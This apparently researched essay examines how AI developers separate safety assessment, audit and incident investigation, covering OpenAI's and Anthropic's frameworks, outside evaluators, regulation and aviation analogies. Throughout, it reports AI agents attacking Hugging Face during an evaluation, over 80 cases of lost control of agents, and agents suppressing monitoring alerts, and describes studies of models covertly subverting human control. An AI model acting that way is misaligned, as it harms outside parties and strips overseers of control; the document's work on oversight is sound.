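| Review cases of misalignment that staff flag | Safety and alignment teams | Senior safety and alignment leaders | Reporting scheme, September |
| Review safety concerns that staff escalate | Compliance, with subject experts | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, as appropriate | Concerns policy, January |

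The first "not stated" may matter little, because OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more about release decisions. The "not stated" for incident investigation matters more, because an investigator who reports to the head of evaluation is in a much weaker position than one who reports to the board.

At OpenAI, the same response teams contain an incident and determine its root cause, which can cut an investigation short. The company then takes longer-term steps to address the cause, and "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". A retrospective would be the natural place to ask why nobody stopped the evaluations on 27 June, but the framework does not specify who decides whether one is needed.

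For audit, the framework provides "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether the company's risk management functions follow it. Reviewers could confirm that a team completed a required test, but they would probably not notice a broken test harness. The legal team also oversees changes to the framework, so it helps maintain the rules it checks. Legal and compliance staff belong to the second line in the Three Lines Model, and the framework does not mention a third line.

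OpenAI tests its security controls through outside audits and certification, and by having people try to break in. Its framework describes no comparable audit of the capability tests, although a faulty test can do as much damage as a weak security control.

Under the framework, OpenAI's risk assessments may draw on investigations of serious incidents, and such an incident can lead the company to update its report on a model covered by EU law. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so would no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to record similar conditions for their findings.

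The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released. It covers models in internal use only "in some cases", for risks that come from getting around oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so it is unclear whether the framework required anyone to check beforehand that the evaluation was safe. Because the incident response plan has a broader scope, the company had clearer arrangements for handling such an event than for assessing the risk in advance.

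Under OpenAI's reporting scheme, as Gulf News describes it, whoever examines a flagged case has to establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to tell the public. Establishing the cause is not listed, a gap that probably exists because the scheme is meant for deciding on disclosure. The most complex cases may lead to a broader safety review. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI also wants to work with other developers, outside researchers and regulators on more objective criteria for disclosure.

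The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board appears to have real power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, cites court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, its requests for more data had delayed other models, and nobody had pushed back. NASA's safety staff had no comparable record before the Columbia accident. The campaign calls the committee's record encouraging, but notes that the reasons for the delays are not public and doubts that OpenAI's nonprofit parent is independent enough of the business. The committee also needs someone to tell it when to delay a release, and OpenAI's published framework gives it no internal auditors for this purpose.

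### Twelve safety frameworks compared

Like OpenAI, other AI developers tend to say little about audit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each developer on each criterion, they gave a score, the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

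Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where the median score was 20 per cent and the best practices combined would have scored 75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods of analysing AI risks do not exist yet. If so, developers could improve their governance without waiting for new research, using measures companies already understand, such as giving an auditor a route to the board.

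Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal audit. Scores were also low for having a dedicated executive risk officer, a senior manager who would lead the second line. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, documented no such position.

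A zero means that the company's safety framework gives internal auditors no role. The company may still have internal auditors, as Schuett noted of big technology companies. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether commitments exist, not how good they are, that a company may do more or less than it has written down, and that scoring involves judgement. They also took their benchmark from earlier work that one of them led. A company with a different idea of good risk management could therefore score badly, though it would struggle to argue that nobody needs to check whether it follows its own rules.

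The scores also apply to older documents. Anthropic's page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) records a new version of its policy that took effect in February 2026, and OpenAI's governance framework came out three months later. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve often use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important actions and leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's newer document shares this weakness. For example, it allows the company to consult outside experts but doesn't require it to.

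### What the law and the White House accord ask for

Rules on frontier AI increasingly rely on these frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria.

Of these rules, the eighth commitment in the Code's safety chapter comes closest to the Three Lines Model. It asks signatories to assign responsibility for oversight, ownership of the risks, support and monitoring, and assurance. A large company can satisfy it by giving oversight to a board committee and ownership to the executives who run the relevant business. A different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, would support and monitor them. Someone such as a head of internal audit, with help from an audit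 team or its equivalent, would assure the board that the system works.

The Code separates audit from assessment, and both from the people with deadlines. But the executives responsible for the risks also manage the response to serious incidents, so a developer could follow the Code closely and still have no independent investigator.

OpenAI assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Its public governance framework does not name a head of audit, but the framework only summarizes what the company has prepared for the EU, and the regulator may have seen more detail.

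California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models. They must describe how their internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework, but the law does not require separate departments. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

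This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to hold a retrospective "if needed" is much harder to break than a promise of an independent investigation after every serious incident. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for every framework, such as an auditor who reports to the board.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An auditor who answered to a board committee could have much of the independence the IIA wants from internal audit. But nobody can enforce the accord, and the companies have considerable freedom to decide what their auditors examine.

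### Outsiders as a substitute for internal separation

A developer without internal auditors or investigators could try to rely on outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. Another internal team might well share those blind spots, which is a good reason to use outsiders.

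AI developers have few outside assessors to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that assessors designed their studies inconsistently because they lacked technical standards. A board that receives reports from two assessors may therefore be unable to compare them.

Outsiders have also had to accept limits on what they publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about it. METR had somewhat more control over its later summary on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit the text, but METR approved the final version. METR disclosed these terms in both documents.

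#### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators much closer access by embedding them in the companies. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and can watch how a model develops instead of testing it just before release. Scripps News reported that Anthropic planned to give evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. On 12 September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow.

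Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide, the plan is for the evaluators to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. That scope is broad enough to include audit work.

The funding is a weakness because Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Koopman's definition of independence supports the same conclusion, because an assessor with a partnership to protect has an incentive to avoid upsetting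 the client.

A large firm can supply more staff than a small nonprofit, and it has a reputation with other clients to lose. But the pollution auditors in Gujarat also had other clients, and many still made up readings for the factories that chose and paid them. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding, though Anthropic would still choose the evaluator.

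#### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House accord. The assessors' tasks differ considerably:

| Assessor | Main question | Access or time | Closest job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards notice? | Six people for four months | Safety assessment |
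| METR | Did models misbehave in one large training run in ways that OpenAI's own tests missed? | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Safety assessment |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and researchers | Audit of test methods |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct faults? | "Deep access" to models and systems | Technical help for OpenAI's researchers |

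Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If the first claim is false, OpenAI has to change its training. If the fourth is false, the evidence for the third is much weaker, because models might have tried to subvert control without anyone noticing.

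METR will study OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. METR and Redwood had less freedom when they studied the Hugging Face attack, because they could not run the main model. METR and OpenAI also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, of how well OpenAI's monitors catch misbehaviour, but were still discussing its scope.

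Transluce's work comes closest to auditing. It will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests, which might reveal a problem like the broken harness. A further study of about eight weeks in early 2027 would examine how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but somebody else should assess any safeguards it helps design.

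#### What the assessors may see and publish

Under the terms that Apollo published, OpenAI keeps considerable control over Apollo's access. Apollo can use relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed models, periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, and Apollo must send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI.

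Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for those conclusions, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings. These terms are better than METR's in June, when OpenAI had to approve METR's post.

Another term bars Apollo from publishing anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This term may do little harm when the question is how a model behaves, because the assessors can look at transcripts and run tests. It would be a serious problem in an incident investigation, because schedule pressure and ignored warnings often leave no record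 apart from what people remember. For example, workers told the Columbia board about schedule pressure, but an investigator who needed their managers to confirm it could have made little use of their accounts.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. The article also cites a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Ideally, METR had wanted outside researchers to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

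OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some of these limits. Wider access makes leaks more likely, and a clear scope can keep a short study from covering too much. But neither reason explains why OpenAI should choose whom assessors interview. An employee who has already worked with the relevant secrets is no greater a security risk because an assessor asked to speak to her.

Thezvi welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the assessors are credible. But he argues that they give assessors much less access than an employee has. The agreements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that remain internal.

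His most important objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the central task of an audit. None of them is assigned to explain incidents either, though METR may learn something relevant from the training run. OpenAI has brought in outsiders mostly for safety assessment, which it already does itself, and has left audit and investigation largely to its own staff. Transluce's planned work in 2027 would narrow this gap a little.

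Anthropic has used outsiders more widely than OpenAI. Accenture may carry out something like an audit of Anthropic, and METR is investigating the intrusions by Anthropic's models under wider terms than OpenAI gave it. Anthropic could still limit what the public learns, but it has assigned an outsider to a job that OpenAI's four agreements don't cover.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Outsiders depend on employees who will talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

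Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

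Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They asked the company to keep its promise to outside evaluators and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly.

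OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough internal investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter covered, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It also said that it agreed with the letter on the need to keep models monitorable and was still committed to embedded assessors.

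The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and the researchers cannot easily prove that they shared nothing improper. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to pass information to outsiders can break a confidentiality rule while doing that job conscientiously. In that case, much would depend on whether OpenAI had told Korbak in writing what he could share with METR.

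OpenAI's policy on raising concerns bans retaliation against anyone who takes part in an investigation, and it also makes unauthorised disclosure of confidential information misconduct. An internal team usually investigates such disclosures and reports to the appropriate manager, who has to agree on the outcome. OpenAI may also notify the board's audit committee if the allegations are serious, but it has not said whether it did so in this case. If managers made the final decision, they were judging someone who had just helped outsiders examine the company's failures.

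Whether or not the dismissal was justified, employees who see METR's main contact lose his job with no public explanation of what he did wrong may well tell the next investigator less. A developer could reduce this risk by giving staff who deal with investigators written rules before an outside inquiry starts, and by requiring the board committee to approve any later dismissal of someone who took part. The committee could review the evidence in confidence, which would protect both the company's secrets and the employee.

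The three researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. He is a former employee in a dispute with the company and so has an interest in criticizing it, but the terms Apollo published are consistent with his criticism.

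### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced the four agreements. The complaint names both the nonprofit, OpenAI Foundation, and the business, OpenAI Group PBC. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its unsafe development and testing amounted to a public nuisance, a legal wrong against the community.

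In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", and that this made the attack on Hugging Face entirely foreseeable. He blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports. The complaint also mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI reported these cases to the attorney general's office itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

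OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports on the attack, stronger safeguards and the scheme for reporting misalignment, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). As of 17 November, no court had ruled on any of the claims.

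Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, court-ordered changes could matter far more than the penalties. Those changes might include a separate auditor or investigator, although reports of the lawsuit do not mention such a request.

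The lawsuit could also produce evidence that the outside investigators did not get. METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response, but a court can require documents and testimony about who allowed the evaluations to restart on 7 July. OpenAI's lawyers will have good reason to contest such requests, and any answers may take years.

In the meantime, the case may make companies more cautious about recording their own failures. Bonta's office used cases that OpenAI had reported and cited findings that the company had published, including that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Airlines report safety events under rules that restrict how others can use the information, but OpenAI's voluntary scheme gives it no such protection. Staying silent is also legally risky, because part of the state's case is that OpenAI misled the public about safety. A company that wants to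 limit both risks has reason to investigate thoroughly and publish accurately, but its lawyers may advise it to write down less.

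## How company size and structure change the answer

OpenAI and Anthropic are big enough to give safety assessment, audit and incident investigation to different people. A developer with 15 employees would find this much harder, because three full-time safety posts would take up a fifth of its workforce. At a company of 400, the same three posts would take up less than 1 per cent. But a small company can still train a dangerous model, so it may need this separation even though it hardly has the staff for it.

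### Four kinds of scale

"Scale" can mean the number of staff, the severity of the hazard, the number of units that could repeat a failure, or the amount of activity somebody has to check. Each affects a different part of the answer.

| What grows | What it affects | In the harness case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of staff | How many separate posts the company can fill | Whether anyone except the engineer who wrote the update could audit it |
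| Severity of the hazard | How independent the assessor needs to be | How much harm the model could do with ordinary safeguards |
| Units that could repeat a failure | How much work it takes to spread a lesson | How many teams use the same harness |
| Volume of activity | How many checks people and machines have to make | How many test transcripts somebody has to examine |

A company of 15 people that adapts a model for chemists may face a more serious hazard than a company of 6,000 whose model books hotel rooms. Functional safety standards require assessors to be more independent when the hazard is more serious, so the smaller company would need the more independent assessor, even though it has far fewer people to choose from.

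Headcount is an especially poor guide to the volume of activity because it leaves out AI agents. Scripps News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic has roughly 30,000 of them doing research and engineering work at any given time. If each agent finishes one task a day and the company wants people to read 1 per cent of the records, they would have to read 300 records a day. At ten minutes each, that would take 50 hours, or about seven full-time readers. A company with 15 employees and as many agents would also need about seven readers.

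Anthropic uses between 6 and 12 per cent of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task. Automated systems can therefore do much of the checking, but people still have to check those systems. The amount of work per employee may grow further. The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Such a company would have as much work to audit as a large company, but few people to audit it. The Decoder adds that human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

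However, 30,000 agents may count as a single unit for spreading lessons. If they all run the same model with the same tools, a flaw can affect all of them at once, but a single change can also fix it everywhere. Eight teams of people are harder to correct because somebody has to reach each team and persuade it to change.

### What aviation lets small operators skip

Aviation regulators start with headcount but also look at risk. Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(b) Management system*, an operator counts as "complex" if it has more than 20 full-time equivalent staff in the regulated activity. A smaller operator may be complex if it contracts out a lot of work, flies several types of aircraft, or does risky work. In *Are we a 'complex' or 'non-complex' operator*, EASA told a helicopter operator with five staff that an operator of that size is normally non-complex, but that high-risk commercial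 work or a challenging environment could change this.

EASA's *FAQ n.20080* lists the substantial relief available to non-complex operators. Any airline may give the safety and compliance posts to one person, but in a non-complex operator that person may also be the accountable manager, who runs the company.

| Job | What a small operator may do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Use simple checklists instead of extensive studies | A documented process for managing the risks of any change |
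| Safety management | Give the safety manager's role to the accountable manager or someone in operations, and do without a safety review board | A named person in the role |
| Audit | Let the accountable manager run compliance monitoring, with simple checklists | Competence in the role and independent audits |
| Occurrence handling | Use a simplified process and share the work with similar organisations | Reporting, analysis, follow-up and confidentiality |

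The requirement to document changes comes from the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1);(2);(3);(5) Management system*. It would have helped in the harness case, which began with an update whose effects nobody checked.

An accountable manager who holds all these posts is responsible for nearly everything an auditor would examine, so he will probably have to bring in an outside auditor.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) lets small organisations use a simplified process for handling occurrences if their regulator agrees. They may share the work with organisations of the same kind, and the regulation's preamble says they should be able to outsource it to specialists whom the authorities have approved. The Civil Aviation Agency of Latvia's *Simplified mechanism for occurrence processing in smaller organisations*, which treats companies with 1 to 19 staff as small, accepts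 that they may not have time to investigate every report. It advises them to decide in advance which events to investigate, based on how likely and how serious each problem is.

Several duties remain however small the company is. Pilots, engineers and others on the regulation's list must report a significant occurrence within 72 hours of learning about it, and the company then has 72 hours to tell the authority. It must analyse its occurrences, correct what it can, monitor whether the corrections work and keep its staff informed. If it finds a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. A company that outsources the work is still responsible for it.

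Small AI developers could copy much of this, for example by jointly retaining an investigator whom none of them could afford alone. They would have no regulator to approve the arrangement and receive the results. They may also be competitors, so the investigator would need to keep each company's secrets from the others while warning them about shared faults.

The EU's AI Act says that reporting commitments in codes of practice should reflect differences in companies' size and capacity, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows that small and medium-sized companies may be exempt from some of them. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Code also lets companies choose how to structure their assurance function and whether to staff it internally or externally.

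Aviation rules let a small company combine posts but still require it to file reports, while the EU Code may excuse it from some reporting. Filing fewer reports leaves a small staff more time for the safety work itself. But aviation's approach seems better for learning, because a report from a company of 15 may describe a fault that much larger companies share.

### Laboratories, groups and contractors

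Two developers of the same size may need different arrangements because of how they are owned and organised. In a single laboratory, an auditor can ask somebody in person how they ran a test. But everyone there may depend on the same founder, and Gomez and colleagues note that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. If the founder also controls the board, an auditor who takes a finding to the board is still reporting to the founder. The company then needs at least one director who is neither a founder nor an employee and who can hire outside help without the founder's consent.

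A laboratory inside a large group may be able to use the group's internal audit team, which reports to the parent company's board, not to the head of the laboratory. However, those auditors may know little about AI models, and the parent company may want a release as much as the laboratory does. The parent's board should therefore name the laboratory in the audit plan and give the auditors money to hire specialists from outside the laboratory.

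Subsidiaries create a problem when each has its own legal duties. OpenAI's governance framework makes OpenAI OpCo responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law and OpenAI Ireland responsible for complying with the EU Code. Material changes to the framework go to both the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and OpenAI Ireland's board.

A single broken harness could therefore involve two subsidiaries, two boards and two regulators. If each subsidiary appointed its own investigator, neither investigator might have the right to see all the evidence. One investigator with a mandate from both boards could trace the failure across both subsidiaries and give both boards the same account. OpenAI's framework does not specify whose staff would investigate such a case.

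Aviation regulators face a similar overlap. If a national authority receives an occurrence report about a company certified by EASA, EASA wants the authority to pass the information on. Subsidiaries could adopt the same rule, so that any subsidiary that learns of a failure tells the others that have a duty to act.

A developer that pays contractors to test its models may never see the software that produced a score. EASA's guidance on work that crosses company boundaries says risk assessment should start with identifying everyone involved, including independent experts and organisations without an aviation approval. EASA also calls for written procedures for reporting between organisations, with deadlines, named responsibilities and protection for people who report.

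If a contractor had supplied the broken harness, the developer's investigator would have needed its logs and earlier versions of the software, but she would have had no right to them unless the contract gave her one. The contractor's other customers might be using the same harness, so the contract should also let the contractor warn them without revealing whose model was involved.

### Central, embedded and hub-and-spoke teams

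A company with several units has to decide where its safety specialists work and who manages them. In a central team, they work together under one manager and review work that other units send them. Embedded specialists work inside a research or product team and report to its manager. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, specialists work inside those teams but report to a central unit, which sets their pay and collects what they learn.

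A central team is easier to protect from pressure, but it may hear about problems late. NASA's system safety engineers, for example, were cut off from mainstream engineering. An embedded specialist can notice a strange test result the same afternoon, but the manager who wants to ship the model also decides whether to promote her. She may also never learn that a specialist in another team saw the same thing last month.

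Hub-and-spoke teams keep the specialist close to the work and give her a manager who has no release date to meet. This costs more than embedding alone because someone has to run the hub. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of shared assumptions, since a specialist who has sat with one team for three years may think much as her colleagues do, even if she reports to someone outside it. Moving specialists between teams would help, though each would need time to learn a new system.

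Safety assessment, audit and incident investigation need not be organized the same way. Hub-and-spoke suits safety assessment, because an assessor learns a lot from watching a model develop. Auditors need less daily contact with a team and more independence from it, so they belong in a central unit. An investigation needs a central lead who can borrow specialists from teams that had no part in the incident.

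The number of units affects how lessons should travel. EASA's *FAQ n.19143* gives the growing complexity of procedures, communication and feedback as a reason for expecting more of large operators. If each of *n* units warns all the others directly, the company needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, whereas a central hub needs only *n*:

| Units | Direct links | Links through a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
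| 8 | 28 | 8 |
| 40 | 780 | 40 |

With three units, a hub saves no links at all. With 40, few people would even know whom to call.

Sending warnings through a hub requires fewer links than connecting every unit directly, but it is not more reliable, because each warning has to travel along two links instead of one. Suppose one of eight units needs to warn the other seven, and each link works 95 per cent of the time. All seven would receive a direct warning about 70 per cent of the time, and a warning through the hub about 66 per cent of the time. If the hub records who has replied and tries a second time to reach any unit that has not, its success rate rises to about 93 per cent. A unit in the middle of an incident could also follow up with the others, but it would have less time to do so.

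The hub may be a single person with other duties. According to EASA's *FAQ n.19148*, even a complex operator may give its safety manager another post, as long as she remains the only focal point for the safety management system. Staff still need another way to raise a warning if the hub does not respond to it.

### Three invented developers

The following allocations are reasoned but untested illustrations for three invented developers. The smallest adapts an openly available model to help chemists, and the model may be able to give dangerous help with toxic compounds. The middle one trains its own frontier model for writing software. The largest trains several frontier models, has subsidiaries in the United States and Ireland, and runs 30,000 agents.

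| | 15 people | 400 people | 6,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that could repeat a failure | 1 | 8 | 40 |
| Jobs that share people | Preparing the assessment and responding to incidents | Investigation and audits unrelated to AI safety | None |
| Jobs that share only a manager | None | AI safety audit and investigation | Assessment and incident response |
| Work that goes outside | Final assessment, audit and serious investigations | Specialist model audits, and investigations that involve the auditors' own work | Investigations that involve executives or directors |
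| Who reports to the board | The outside assessor, auditor and investigator | The chief auditor | The chief auditor and the chief investigator, separately |

#### The developer with 15 people

Two engineers test the model, prepare the safety assessment and would respond to an incident. An outside specialist makes the final assessment, because the possible harm is severe and everybody inside the company depends on the next release. A different outsider audits the company once a year, so the assessor does not audit her own judgement. For serious incidents, the company shares a retained investigator with several similar developers. All three outsiders can report to a director who is neither a founder nor an employee.

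The assessor has to run some tests with her own software, because she probably couldn't detect a broken test harness by reading the company's results. She can, however, find weak reasoning just by reading. METR (2026), for example, judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a staff survey's sample size and wording.

If careful tests showed that the model gave chemists no more dangerous help than freely available models do, the company could do the assessment in-house again. One engineer would prepare it and the other would check it. An outside auditor would still do the yearly audit, because two people who work together every day are poorly placed to audit each other.

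#### The developer with 400 people

This company can afford a team of assessors, who work in the eight units but report to a chief risk officer with no responsibility for research or products. It also has a chief auditor, who reports to the board and has a small staff and a budget for outside specialists in model audits.

Serious incidents are too rare here to fill a full-time post, so a trained investigator spends most of her time auditing finance and privacy. This keeps her out of the AI safety audits she may later have to criticise, but she reports to the chief auditor, who is involved in them. When an incident involves a process the auditors have approved, an outside investigator takes over and reports directly to the board.

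If the developer belonged to a corporate group with a capable internal audit team, that team could carry out the AI safety audits, and the investigator could report to the developer's own board without going through an auditor. The developer would still need its own assessors, because the group's auditors would lose their independence if they also decided whether each model was safe to release.

#### The developer with 6,000 people

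With 40 units and several models, the company has enough work for permanent teams of assessors, auditors, responders and investigators. The auditors and investigators have separate chiefs because investigators will often have to examine why an audit missed something. Both chiefs report to a board committee, and the boards of the two subsidiaries jointly authorize the chief investigator to follow an incident across the group.

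The assessors and the responders are different people but share a chief risk officer. This lets responders quickly find out what a model can do when they must decide whether to stop a run. The chief risk officer therefore oversees both the judgement that a safeguard was good enough and the response when it fails. For this reason, the investigators see every alert and staff report, so she cannot close an awkward case alone.

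The responders also receive warnings and pass them on, and auditors check a sample of the units that say they have acted on them. The company monitors the agents automatically and has people read a random sample of the records. The auditors test the monitoring by planting known faults.

All this assumes most of the 6,000 people build, test or run models. If 5,600 of them sold office software and only 400 worked in the AI laboratory, the people in many of these posts would have too little to do. The laboratory could then use the arrangement for 400 people, with help from the parent's internal audit team. Aviation's headcount test would lead to a similar result, because it counts only staff in the regulated activity.
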